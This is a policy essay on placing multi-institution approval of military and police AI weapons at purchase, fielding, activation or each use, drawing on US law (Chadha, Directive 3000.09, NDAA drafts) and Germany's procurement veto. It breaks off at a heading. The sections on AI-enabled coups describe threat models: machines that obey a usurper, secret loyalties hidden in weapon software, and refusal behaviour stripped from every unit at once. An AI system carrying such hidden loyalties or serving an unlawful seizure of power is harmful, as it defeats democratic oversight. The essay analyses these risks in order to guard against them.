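# Where to Place Multi-Institution Approval of Military and Police AI: Purchase, Fielding, Activation or Each Use

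## The four points at which AI force can be approved

Armed forces and police are acquiring weapons in which software does part of the work that a pilot, a gunner or an officer used to do. Some of these machines only steer themselves to a place that a person has chosen. An autonomous weapon system goes further: once someone has activated it, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. (SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the weapons at the centre of the UN talks on the subject in nearly the same words.)

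By default the executive branch decides when to use AI weapons, because it runs both the army and the police. A law can change this by requiring multi-institution approval, which means consent from bodies that do not answer to the same superior, such as a president and a legislature. Each body then holds a veto. The law's drafters have to choose which institutions must consent and the approval point, which is the step that cannot proceed without that consent. The approval point can be the purchase of a system, its fielding in a region or a domestic role, its activation, or each use of force.

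Five US senators introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026, according to the law and policy site Just Security, ahead of the Senate's work on the annual defense policy act.

### One drone fleet, from budget to strike

The American LUCAS drone (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System) is a convenient example because it went through every stage quickly and partly in public view. It is a one-way attack drone, meaning it flies into its target and explodes. Defense News (2026) reported a price of around $35,000, a range of around 500 miles and a maximum payload of 40 pounds.

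The first point is purchase, the decision to develop or buy a system and pay for it. Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, Congress authorizes programs and appropriates funds, and the Defense Department signs contracts with manufacturers. Congress already has real power over purchases. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money for the department's planned command for autonomous forces is to come from a budget bill whose passage is in doubt.

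Approval at purchase gives only coarse control, though. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), a reprint of a November 2026 department release, puts the year's spending at about $782 million. This covered over 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, all for Central Command, the US military command for the Middle East. At the LUCAS price, 1,300 drones would cost about $46 million, less than 6 percent of the total, though some of them may be other models. A legislator who votes on the total has little say over the drones in particular, and a law that applied only above a high dollar threshold would miss them.

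The next point is fielding, which means releasing a delivered system to units for a stated mission, region or domestic role. A drone in a depot has been delivered but not yet fielded. CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) publicly announced this step for LUCAS. On 3 December 2025 the command disclosed that it had a squadron of the drones in the region, four months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to buy and field cheap drones faster.

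An agency can also field a system again for a new use without a new purchase, and so without a vote on funding. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes an Army vision of launching such drones at warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe. Similarly, a police force could assign a machine it bought for border patrol to crowd control.

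Activation switches a fielded system into a mode in which it can use force, and an engagement is a single application of force against a target. LUCAS reached both points on 28 February 2026. In a statement quoted by Task & Purpose, Central Command said that in the opening hours of its strikes on Iran it had used low-cost one-way attack drones in combat for the first time.

For a drone of this sort, activation and use may nearly coincide. Central Command describes LUCAS as "designed to operate autonomously", but that could mean only that the drone flies itself to coordinates a person entered. If so, the launch order both activates the weapon and sets its target. When a weapon patrols an area and picks its own targets, one activation can lead to dozens of engagements that no person decides on individually. Activation and each use are therefore clearly separate approval points only for autonomous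 weapons, and requiring a person to approve each engagement removes most of what makes those weapons autonomous.

The squadron went from public announcement to first combat in 87 days. Hegseth's order to speed up came about seven months before the strikes, less than one annual budget cycle.

The department also wants to push the stages closer together. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth's promise for the planned command: "We will fuse procurement with operations at scale." The command still needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027, but his interim team is to move decisions and money nearer to front-line units. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports that the manufacturer Machina has a $9 million contract to prove that it can build LUCAS drones with robots at remote locations. A statute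 that tied fielding to shipment from the United States would not cover drones built inside the theater, so a drafter does better to define each approval point by what a unit becomes able to do.

### Few early decisions, many late ones

The fleet also shows the basic trade-off between the four placements. Suppose that all 1,300 drones are LUCAS, that three regional commands receive them, and that crews launch them twenty at a time (an assumed number for the arithmetic).

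| Approval point | Decisions for this fleet | What the approver can judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | 1 | Whether the state should own this weapon |
| Fielding | 3 | Whether this region and mission call for it |
| Activation | 65 | Whether this operation should go ahead |
| Each use | Up to 1,300 | Whether this target is a proper one |

A legislature can spend months on one decision and could manage three, but it cannot hold 1,300 votes, and no one would want it to try during a missile attack. However, approving early means consenting to acts that nobody can yet describe. A member of Congress who backed cheap drones in 2025 did not thereby have a view on striking any particular building in Iran. The approver of a single strike can look at the actual target, but has perhaps minutes to decide and gets every fact from the people asking permission.

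Consent to a purchase is also hard to take back, because a veto over buying weapons has no effect once the military has them. LUCAS is a partial exception because each drone works only once, so the military has to keep asking Congress for money to buy more. A reusable ground robot gives the legislature much less of this repeated control, which may be limited to funding for spare parts and software support.

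### The soldier who refuses

Executives have commanded armies for centuries without asking a legislature about each strike, but armies and police forces have always had a check inside them. An order to arrest legislators or shoot into a crowd has to pass through officers, pilots and constables, any of whom can refuse or obey too slowly for the order to work. AI can remove that check, which is part of the reason new approvals are needed.

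Even dictators depend on other people, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI may remove this check. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too, so a plotter has little hope of a following. If machines that obey the plotter replace the soldiers, the plotter no longer needs one. The machines need not replace every soldier, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

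Davidson and his co-authors think a democracy could build such a force without anyone planning a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the military and so has a respectable reason to demand that its machines obey. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when an order may be unlawful, and commanders may not trust it to judge. Governments at war, or under the threat of one, may deploy the machines before they settle the command rules.

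There are three decent replies to this argument. First, human refusal is an unreliable check. Davidson and his co-authors note over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all at a time when no one could do without human soldiers. Their point is strongest for established democracies, where refusal has been more dependable. Second, machines could refuse too. Developers could train them to obey the law over any commander, and software does not fear a court martial. Davidson and his co-authors favour this, but whoever controls the software could remove the refusal from every unit at once, whereas a plotter has to win over soldiers group by group. Third, the argument concerns AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote. A LUCAS squadron still has people in it who can refuse, although the check is weaker there than in an infantry battalion.

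Approval law also covers only some of the danger. The Forethought report lists four routes to a coup with military AI. One is a command structure that puts a single person's orders above the law, which an approver can look for at purchase or fielding. Another is a secret loyalty that a developer has hidden in the software, which might pass every approval because the approver does not know about it. The other two are hackers seizing the weapons, which involves no approval, and officials secretly building a new force, which also avoids approval unless someone notices the spending. Security and technical audits have to deal with much of what approval misses.

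### Several officials, several institutions, one operator

Davidson and his co-authors want no one person to control enough military AI to stage a coup, and they suggest two ways to prevent this. Junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general can reach the whole force only through human subordinates. Or large groups of weapons could act together, but only on orders that several people have approved. Larger changes of objective would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. More speculatively, they suggest a hard rule against autonomous weapons firing on domestic citizens, which would leave any human insurrection to the human army. They also want an off-switch that does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. They say they are very uncertain which rules would work best.

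By 2026 Forethought was addressing legislators more directly. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for rules that make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opposition. Its proposals include multi-party authorization, a cap on the autonomous force that any one person can command, and geofencing (software limits that stop a weapon from working outside a set area). It argues for putting such rules into statute because the present American rule is a Pentagon directive, which the department could rescind at any time. It cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 as an example of the kind of check that could be lost, and concedes that some of the rules may slow adoption in the face of foreign competition.

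Multi-party authorization falls short of multi-institution approval when all the parties belong to one chain of command. If a defense secretary and two generals must all sign an order, a president who wants it signed can replace all three. Requiring their signatures still helps, because it lets more people refuse and makes secrecy harder. Of the arrangements in the 2025 report, only the court veto clearly brings in a body the president does not command.

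A single operator's approval of a strike is even further from institutional consent. Debates about autonomous weapons often focus on whether a human must confirm each target, which matters a good deal for errors and for the laws of war. But the operator works for the commander who ordered the mission, and the confirmation can be weak even as a safeguard against mistakes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, criticise the presumption that human judgment is preserved as long as software only recommends targets, since people under time pressure struggle to verify recommendations independently. A legislature, however, cannot judge whether a particular vehicle is an ambulance or an ammunition truck. Operator confirmation and institutional consent serve different purposes, and a law can require both.

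### Three tests for any placement

An approval requirement is enforceable if the approver can see a breach and stop it. Approval at purchase is fairly enforceable because contracts and appropriations leave records and Congress can withhold the next year's money. Approval at activation is harder to enforce because activation may happen on a classified network, where the approver hears of it only from the people it is supposed to check. According to the 2026 Forethought post, legislatures often lack both the access and the capacity to oversee military and intelligence work.

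Robustness means that people would still follow the rule in a real emergency. If the law required a vote before a ship's defenses could fire at an incoming missile, the crew would rightly break it the first time a missile came, and commanders would then have less reason to take the rest of the law seriously.

Resistance is how hard it is for a usurper to get around the rule. A usurper is someone, usually already in office, who tries to take or keep power unlawfully by using the state's armed systems. Usurpers are harder to stop than careless officials because they can usually use the powers of office to appoint the people who sign, classify the records and declare the emergency.

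Letting an official waive the approval rule is the simplest way to keep it workable in an emergency, but a usurper will then claim that there is an emergency. Requiring approval before purchase mostly avoids this problem, since few emergencies depend on a procurement vote, but it does little against a usurper who inherits weapons that earlier governments bought lawfully. Requiring approval for each use applies directly to a usurper's order to fire, but it is also the hardest requirement to meet in a real emergency.

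## What makes an approval binding, and what US rules require now

A rule can require several signatures before a weapon reaches the troops and still leave the decision with one person. A drafter can ask four questions to check whether a rule gives anyone a real veto. Is the approver outside the chain of command? Does the approver's silence block the step or permit it? Who can waive the rule? What happens to an official who ignores it?

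The chain of command matters because a president can replace officials who refuse to sign but cannot fire legislators or judges. Members of independent commissions used to have some protection from removal, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to remove the people who run executive agencies. An American drafter should therefore not expect a new board inside the executive branch to stay independent for long.

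Legislatures are slow and busy, and on most questions they do nothing, so it matters what happens when they don't act. If inaction blocks a step, the people who want the weapon have to build a majority, but if inaction permits the step, the opponents have to.

If the official who wants a weapon can also waive the approval requirement, he can override a veto whenever he wants. A waiver weakens the veto less if someone else must grant it, or if it lapses within days unless the legislature confirms it.

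The penalty for breaching an approval requirement makes little difference while everyone means to obey. It also does little to deter a usurper directly, because he has already decided to break more serious laws. It mainly affects the subordinates he needs, who may be punished for their part after he is gone.

### INS v. Chadha and the end of the one-house veto

Beginning in 1932, Congress wrote "legislative vetoes" into statutes. These statutes gave the executive a power but let one house, both houses or sometimes a single committee cancel a particular use of it. The president could not block the cancellation. Under a one-house veto, the Pentagon could have fielded an armed robot, and a majority of either house could have canceled that decision.

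The Supreme Court ended the practice in INS v. Chadha (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and in 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The immigration statute let either house of Congress overturn such a suspension, and in December 1975 the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five others, without a debate or a recorded vote.

Chadha won seven to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House's vote was lawmaking, whatever its form, because it changed Chadha's legal rights and overrode a decision that a statute had entrusted to the attorney general. With a few exceptions named in the Constitution, Congress can make law only if both houses pass a measure and present it to the president, who may veto it. Two weeks later the Court affirmed a lower-court ruling against vetoes by both houses acting together, since those also left the president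 out.

Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 statutory provisions that the decision put at risk, including ones on war powers and arms sales. He thought Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing over power with no control over its use.

Drafters still have some lawful options. Congress can require a joint resolution of approval, which makes the step unlawful until both houses pass the resolution and the president signs it. It can provide for a joint resolution of disapproval, which lets the step go ahead unless Congress passes a law to stop it. Or it can require notification, often with a waiting period before the executive may act. The Chadha majority expressly accepted waiting periods because Congress can stop the step during the wait only by passing an ordinary law.

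Congress needs far fewer votes to stop a weapon when the law requires its approval than when the law only lets it disapprove. A president who wants a weapon will veto a resolution of disapproval, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto, so 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to save the weapon. Under a rule of approval, 51 senators or 218 representatives can stop it, even by never holding a vote. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, pointed out in a 1984 lecture that requiring approval by statute could reproduce much of the old one-house veto without breaking the rule in Chadha.

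Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, describe the Democrat Hakeem Jeffries as the presumptive speaker of the House from 3 January 2027. With an approval rule in force, for example, his majority could keep a new autonomous weapon out of service by itself, whereas with a disapproval rule it would also need the Senate and, after a veto, enough Republican votes to reach two-thirds of each chamber.

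The case against approval rules is that they make it easy to block things for bad reasons. A chamber could hold up a useful weapon to extract something unrelated, and the 2026 defense bill gives some idea of how. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that House leaders arranged to attach a voter-identification measure to the bill, and that President Trump had said he would sign nothing else until that measure reached him. A committee chair could also keep an approval resolution from a vote even if most members support it. The usual remedy is a fast-track procedure, which fixes a date for the vote, limits debate and bars amendments. This leaves much less room for holding up an approval to win unrelated demands, though a majority that simply dislikes the president can still vote no.

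Requiring the consent of only the armed services committees can also weaken an approval rule. Congress has enacted hundreds of these committee vetoes since 1983, and agencies often comply because they need the committees' goodwill, but presidents routinely treat them as requirements only to notify the committees.

The other mistake is to leave unclear whether an appropriation counts as approval. In 1999, Congress passed an emergency appropriation for the bombing of Kosovo. The Justice Department later argued that this had authorized the fighting to continue past the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution, although the resolution includes a warning against inferring consent from appropriations. An AI weapons law should provide that a later appropriation counts as approval only if it names both the system and the law's approval section.

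Chadha is a ruling on the federal Constitution, so it does not stop a city council from requiring its own consent before city police deploy an armed robot, and foreign parliaments can adopt any arrangement their own constitutions allow. But some US state courts have struck down their legislatures' vetoes on similar reasoning, so anyone drafting a state law has to check that state's case law.

### Disapproval in practice: arms sales

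Foreign arms sales are the best test of a power to disapprove, because Congress has had a formal chance to stop large ones since 1974. The president notifies Congress of a proposed sale and then waits, normally 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and a few other close allies. The law originally let the two houses block a sale without the president's signature. After Chadha, Congress amended it in February 1986 to require a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto.

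The new rule was first seriously tested within months, when Congress voted against Ronald Reagan's proposed sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia by 73 to 22 in the Senate and 356 to 62 in the House. Under the pre-1986 rule, those votes would have blocked the sale. Reagan dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution. On 5 June 1986 the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

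In May 2019 the Trump administration used the emergency waiver in the Arms Export Control Act, which lets the president skip the waiting period by declaring that an emergency requires the sale. The Act does not define an emergency. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited threats from Iran and pushed through 22 transactions worth about $8 billion to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. In June the Senate passed resolutions against all 22, with at most 53 votes in favour. The House passed three of them in July, and Trump vetoed all three. The Senate failed to override the vetoes, with at most 46 votes in favour.

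Between 1986 and 2025 no joint resolution of disapproval stopped an arms sale, but Congress had more influence than that record suggests. Reagan gave up the Stingers after both houses voted against him, and administrations drop or change some proposals before they notify anyone. They also usually wait for the leaders of the foreign affairs committees to clear a sale informally. Senator Robert Menendez had used this practice to hold up precision munitions for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates since 2018, and his hold was a large part of what the 2019 emergency overrode. The informal veto had worked for about a year, until the executive decided that it wanted the sale more than good relations with the committee, and it would not restrain a usurper, who would not value those relations at all.

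The arms-sale rule therefore fails to make approval binding, both because a sale can proceed if Congress does nothing and because the executive can waive review by declaring an emergency. Fixing only one of these flaws would not have been enough in 2019. If the law had required approval but kept a waiver for undefined emergencies, Pompeo could have made the same declaration.

### Money, prosecution and lawsuits

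Congress's strongest control is over money. The Constitution forbids payments from the Treasury without an appropriation, so Congress can bar spending on fielding a system until both houses have approved it. Because fuel, transport, software support and operators' pay also need funding, a spending ban can cover weapons that the army already owns. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available, and a knowing and wilful breach can bring two years in prison.

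The Bergdahl exchange shows how far a funding condition binds in practice. Congress had barred the Defense Department from using its funds to transfer a detainee out of Guantánamo unless the secretary notified Congress 30 days beforehand. On 31 May 2014 the department sent five Taliban detainees to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl without giving that notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the department had broken both the funding condition and the Antideficiency Act by spending at least $988,400 on the transfer. The department argued that the condition would be unconstitutional if applied to this case, and the auditors did not rule on that. Nobody was charged, and nobody appears ever to have been prosecuted under the Antideficiency Act.

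Spending limits still have force because the Pentagon has to keep asking Congress for money. Rosenberg and Rainey report that in early December 2026 Senate Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could bar funds for offensive operations against Iran while paying to replace used munitions. Congress can make that bargain because the Pentagon has run down its stocks.

Officials can also look for money elsewhere. In the 1980s Congress restricted and then banned military aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Staff of the National Security Council continued the aid with donations from foreign governments and profits from secret arms sales to Iran. A funding condition on AI weapons should cover gifts, transfers between agencies and equipment that a contractor lends for free.

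The Iran-Contra affair shows how criminal penalties can fail. Juries convicted Oliver North and John Poindexter, but appeals courts overturned the convictions because testimony the two men had given Congress under immunity might have tainted the trials. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others in December 1992. Federal prosecutors work for the president, who can pardon federal crimes. Since Trump v. United States (2024), a former president has absolute immunity for acts within his core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts.

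The officers and contractors who carry out an order have no such immunity, and a pardon for them depends on the president staying in office and keeping his promises. Most federal crimes must be prosecuted within five years, so the time to prosecute an offence committed early in a presidential term could run out soon after the term ends. A ten-year limit, which would take one line to draft, would let a later administration bring the case.

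Standing rules can block lawsuits because they require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In Raines v. Byrd (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six members of Congress lacked standing to challenge a statute they claimed had diluted their votes. The Court attached some importance to the fact that neither house had authorized them to sue. A whole chamber has a stronger claim to standing. In 2020 a federal appeals court let the House sue over money diverted to a border wall, but the case became moot and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling, so it is not binding precedent.

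Individuals also have trouble suing. Army captain Nathan Smith sued in 2016, arguing that Congress had never approved the war against Islamic State in which he was serving, and a district judge dismissed the case. In a comparable police case, City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), officers had stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him unconscious. The Supreme Court held that he could claim damages but could not get an order against the practice, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Someone injured by an unapproved police robot would probably be in the same position.

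A statute can improve the odds of enforcement in court by authorizing either house to sue, naming the court and setting a short deadline for a ruling. But Congress cannot waive the Constitution's requirement of a concrete injury, and judges are reluctant to second-guess military operations. Courts are more likely to help at purchase and fielding than at activation, because the earlier stages involve contracts and leave months for litigation.

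### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the current version, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to confirm each target, despite frequent reports that it does.

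For covered systems it adds a senior review to the ordinary weapons tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists who must approve. Formal development requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior officer in the armed forces. Fielding requires a second approval from the policy under secretary and the vice chairman, along with approval from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who replaces the research under secretary. A working group that includes the department's lawyers and its chief tester advises them.

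The directive already has two approval points, one near purchase and one at fielding. It has none at activation or for each engagement, and leaves those decisions to commanders acting under the laws of war and their rules of engagement.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It generally does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. The same is true of some weapons that can pick their own targets, chiefly defenses that protect crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles while an operator supervises.

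These exemptions are mostly sensible, since a ship shouldn't need three signatures to upgrade its missile defense. But they give the department an incentive to describe a system as semi-autonomous. The LUCAS drone that the United States used against Iran would probably need no senior review if it only flies to coordinates a person entered, but a software update that let it choose among targets in an area could bring it under the rule. The directive does require new testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The boundary is also disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for counting the targeting software as part of the weapon.

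Outsiders can hardly check how the department draws the line. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed a lethal autonomous weapon.

The directive handles silence well, because a system that needs review cannot go forward until all three officials approve it. It handles the other questions badly.

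The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, that any of the reviewing officials can ask for the waiver. The deputy secretary outranks all of them except, arguably, the vice chairman, and works directly for the secretary. Neither has to persuade anyone outside the Pentagon that the need is urgent.

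Enforcement is weak too. A soldier can be punished under military law for disobeying a regulation, but his superiors decide whether to bring charges. Outsiders have little chance of enforcing an internal directive in court, and the secretary can amend or cancel it without asking Congress.

Above all, the four reviewing officials belong to one institution. The three under secretaries answer to the secretary of defense, who answers to the president. The vice chairman is a military officer with a fixed term, which may give him some independence, but the president can remove him, as Trump removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Q. Brown, in February 2025. The Senate confirms all four officials but has no say in what they approve, and a president can often fill a vacancy with an acting official for months.

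The reviews are still useful because the officials have different jobs. A policy under secretary, for example, may notice a diplomatic danger that an engineer would miss. The reviews can catch a carelessly run program or an ambitious general, but they cannot stop a president who takes the time to replace the officials.

### What Congress hears, and when

Congress has responded by requiring notice and reports. The defense act for fiscal year 2024 required the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act added an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

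The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the secretary to notify the defense committees in writing of every waiver under Directive 3000.09, with the reason for it, a description of the system and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The requirement is now part of the permanent US Code and also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09.

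The secretary has 30 days after issuing the waiver to notify the committees. For arms sales, the 30-day period comes before the sale goes ahead, so Congress has a chance to act in time. If the secretary issued a waiver on the first day of a month-long campaign, the notice could reach the committees after the campaign was over. Section 1061 itself sets no penalty for a late or missing notice, and it gives the committees no power to end a waiver.

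Basumallik and colleagues also note that Section 1061 requires the secretary to state a waiver's anticipated duration but not to write again if he extends it, so an "urgent" exception could last for years. They recommend requiring updates on extended and open-ended waivers.

The duty to report waivers also depends on the directive continuing to require a review. If a new version dropped the senior review for some class of weapon, there would be no waiver to report. The committees would be notified of the change under the 2024 provision, up to 30 days after it took effect.

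### The ordered rewrite and the 2027 defense act

That possibility became less remote on 5 June 2026, when Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. Basumallik and colleagues quote its aim of adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording is compatible with careful safeguards, but it points toward obedience within the executive branch and adds no approver outside it. DefenseScoop reports that a week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked for answers by 26 June.

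The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Public reporting up to early December 2026 contains no sign of a published rewrite, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it.

Hegseth has been changing other approval procedures by memo. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the department's slow approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. The reform may well be good, but the secretary needed no one's consent to make it.

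The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting the autonomous weapons reviews into statute in its draft of the 2027 defense act, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill that two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted that language into the base text. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin had offered separate bills.

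The draft would codify the directive's review process and set standards for testing. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would not limit autonomy in general, and the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would assign the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

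Codification would be a gain because a secretary could no longer abolish the reviews by memo, and a president would need an act of Congress to end them. But the same officials would sign. The committee's text also does not directly address the existing waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues think it unclear whether the waiver would survive. The department would presumably say that it does, so a drafter who wants to end or limit the waiver should say so in the text.

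The House version is looser. It would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures that identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force. Those procedures would help investigators after a wrongful strike but would not add a veto.

| Rule | Approver outside the chain of command? | Effect of silence | Who can waive it | Penalty for breach |
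| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 review | No | Blocks | Deputy secretary of defense | Internal discipline |
| Waiver notice, 2026 act | Congress receives notice but approves nothing | Permits | No waiver in the section | None in the section |
| Senate committee's 2027 text | No | Blocks | Unclear | Breach of a statute, with the usual difficulty over who can sue |
| Joint resolution of approval (not current law for these weapons) | Yes | Blocks | Whoever the statute names | Whatever the statute attaches, ideally a bar on funds |

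As of 5 December 2026, Congress has not finalized the 2027 defense act. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the Iran war. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward combining the act with a stopgap spending bill before government funding expires on 11 December. He said negotiators might release a text that weekend. The autonomy provisions could still change or be dropped.

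Directive 3000.09 binds only the Defense Department, and the House and Senate provisions would apply only to that department. None of them requires signatures for an armed robot that belongs to a city police force or a federal law enforcement agency.

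## Approval before purchase

A purchase veto stops an agency from acquiring a weapon until a body outside its chain of command agrees. Germany's national parliament approves large defense contracts one at a time, and California requires elected local bodies to approve the military equipment of their police. Both have applied these rules to machines that can kill.

### What the veto can attach to

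The simplest trigger for approval is a budget line. The legislature already votes on the budget, so the veto adds no work. But legislators see only a heading and a total, so the agency can then buy whatever fits the heading.

Under a contract threshold, the legislature reviews a particular deal with a seller, a price and a quantity. But the threshold gives an agency a reason to split one purchase into several, and an agency can buy many cheap weapons without reaching it. At the LUCAS price of $35,000, a contract just under $25 million buys about 700 drones.

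A law can instead require approval for a type of system, such as autonomous weapons. This covers the first unit, whatever it costs. It also leads to disputes over the definition, and the agency that wants the weapon usually gets to classify it first.

The law can also cap the number of systems an agency may hold. A cap stops a fleet from growing through purchases too small for anyone to bother opposing, while letting the agency replace its losses without asking again. But someone outside the agency has to be able to count the systems, and a count doesn't reflect improvements to them.

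A rule based on weapon type, combined with a cap on quantity, suits armed AI better than a spending threshold, because the weapons are cheap and much of their danger comes from their numbers. Control of funding is still the best way to enforce either the type rule or the cap.

### Germany's 25-million-euro procedure

The German defense ministry needs approval from the Budget Committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it signs a contract worth more than €25 million. If the committee does not act, the ministry cannot sign. The finance ministry submits each contract to the committee separately. For a 2026 drone contract, a Bundestag agenda lists a lead reviewer from the governing Christian Democrats and one from each of the four other parliamentary groups, three of which are in opposition.

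The governing coalition has a majority on the committee, so this veto is weaker than one held by a president's opponents in Congress. But a junior coalition partner can use it too. In 2016 the defense ministry decided to lease the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that can carry missiles. The lease signed in June 2018 restricted the drones to unarmed reconnaissance, according to Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs*. Parliament approved them on that basis, and the Social Democrats, then the junior partner in Angela Merkel's government, held up a plan to arm them, according to AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022).

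Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the delay, and the committee approved the munitions on 6 April 2022, 41 days after the invasion began. Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* puts the order at €152 million, from the Israeli state company Rafael. Finabel's *Olaf Scholz's Ruling Coalition Agrees on 152 Million Euros* lists 60 missiles for training and 80 for possible combat, and describes a draft committee resolution that allowed combat use only with parliament's explicit approval. That condition linked the purchase to the Bundestag's separate power over deployments.

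The Heron case is good evidence that a purchase veto can apply to a machine the government already has, since the missiles needed their own contract. The veto worked only because that contract was large. The price was €152 million for 140 missiles, which may include training and support. At that rate, 20 missiles would have cost about €22 million and needed no approval.

The next test was the purchase of loitering munitions, one-way attack drones that can circle over an area before they strike. The ministry signed trial contracts in 2025, and on 25 February 2026 the committee approved the first series order, worth €540 million. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* lists about €270 million each for 4,300 HX-2 drones from Helsing and 2,200 Virtus drones from Stark Defence. The companies are due to start deliveries in early 2027,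 mainly for a German brigade in Lithuania.

The ministry planned framework contracts worth about €4.4 billion through 2029 (some reports say €4.3 billion). The committee capped each company's contract at €1 billion. Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that the ministry must get further approval before exceeding the cap. Großwald describes a stricter condition, that the ministry must return for approval of every further order.

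| Committee decision | First order | Ceiling or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heron TP missiles, April 2022 | €152 million | Combat use only with parliament's explicit approval (draft resolution) |
| HX-2 and Virtus, February 2026 | €540 million | €1 billion per company, then renewed approval |
| Rheinmetall FV-014 drones, spring 2026 | About €300 million | Framework of about €1 billion |
| More Heron TP weapons, November 2026 | Over €250 million | None reported |

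A spending cap only loosely limits how many weapons can be bought. At the prices in the first order, €1 billion would buy about 16,000 HX-2s or 8,000 Virtuses, and if mass production halved the price, the same cap would allow twice as many. A committee concerned about fleet size should limit the number of weapons directly.

These conditions also have less legal force than the trade outlet Großwald suggests when it calls them binding. *Maßgabebeschlüsse des Haushaltsausschusses* (2023), by the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, concludes that such resolutions do not in principle bind the government, because the committee has only the powers that the whole Bundestag gives it. A condition becomes binding when the budget itself repeats it, or when the budget freezes the money and lets only the committee release it. Even without that, a ministry has reason to comply,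 since it will need the same committee's approval for its next contract. A drafter shouldn't rely on this incentive, so the threshold, the cap and the duty to return all belong in the statute or the budget act.

### How closely the committee looks

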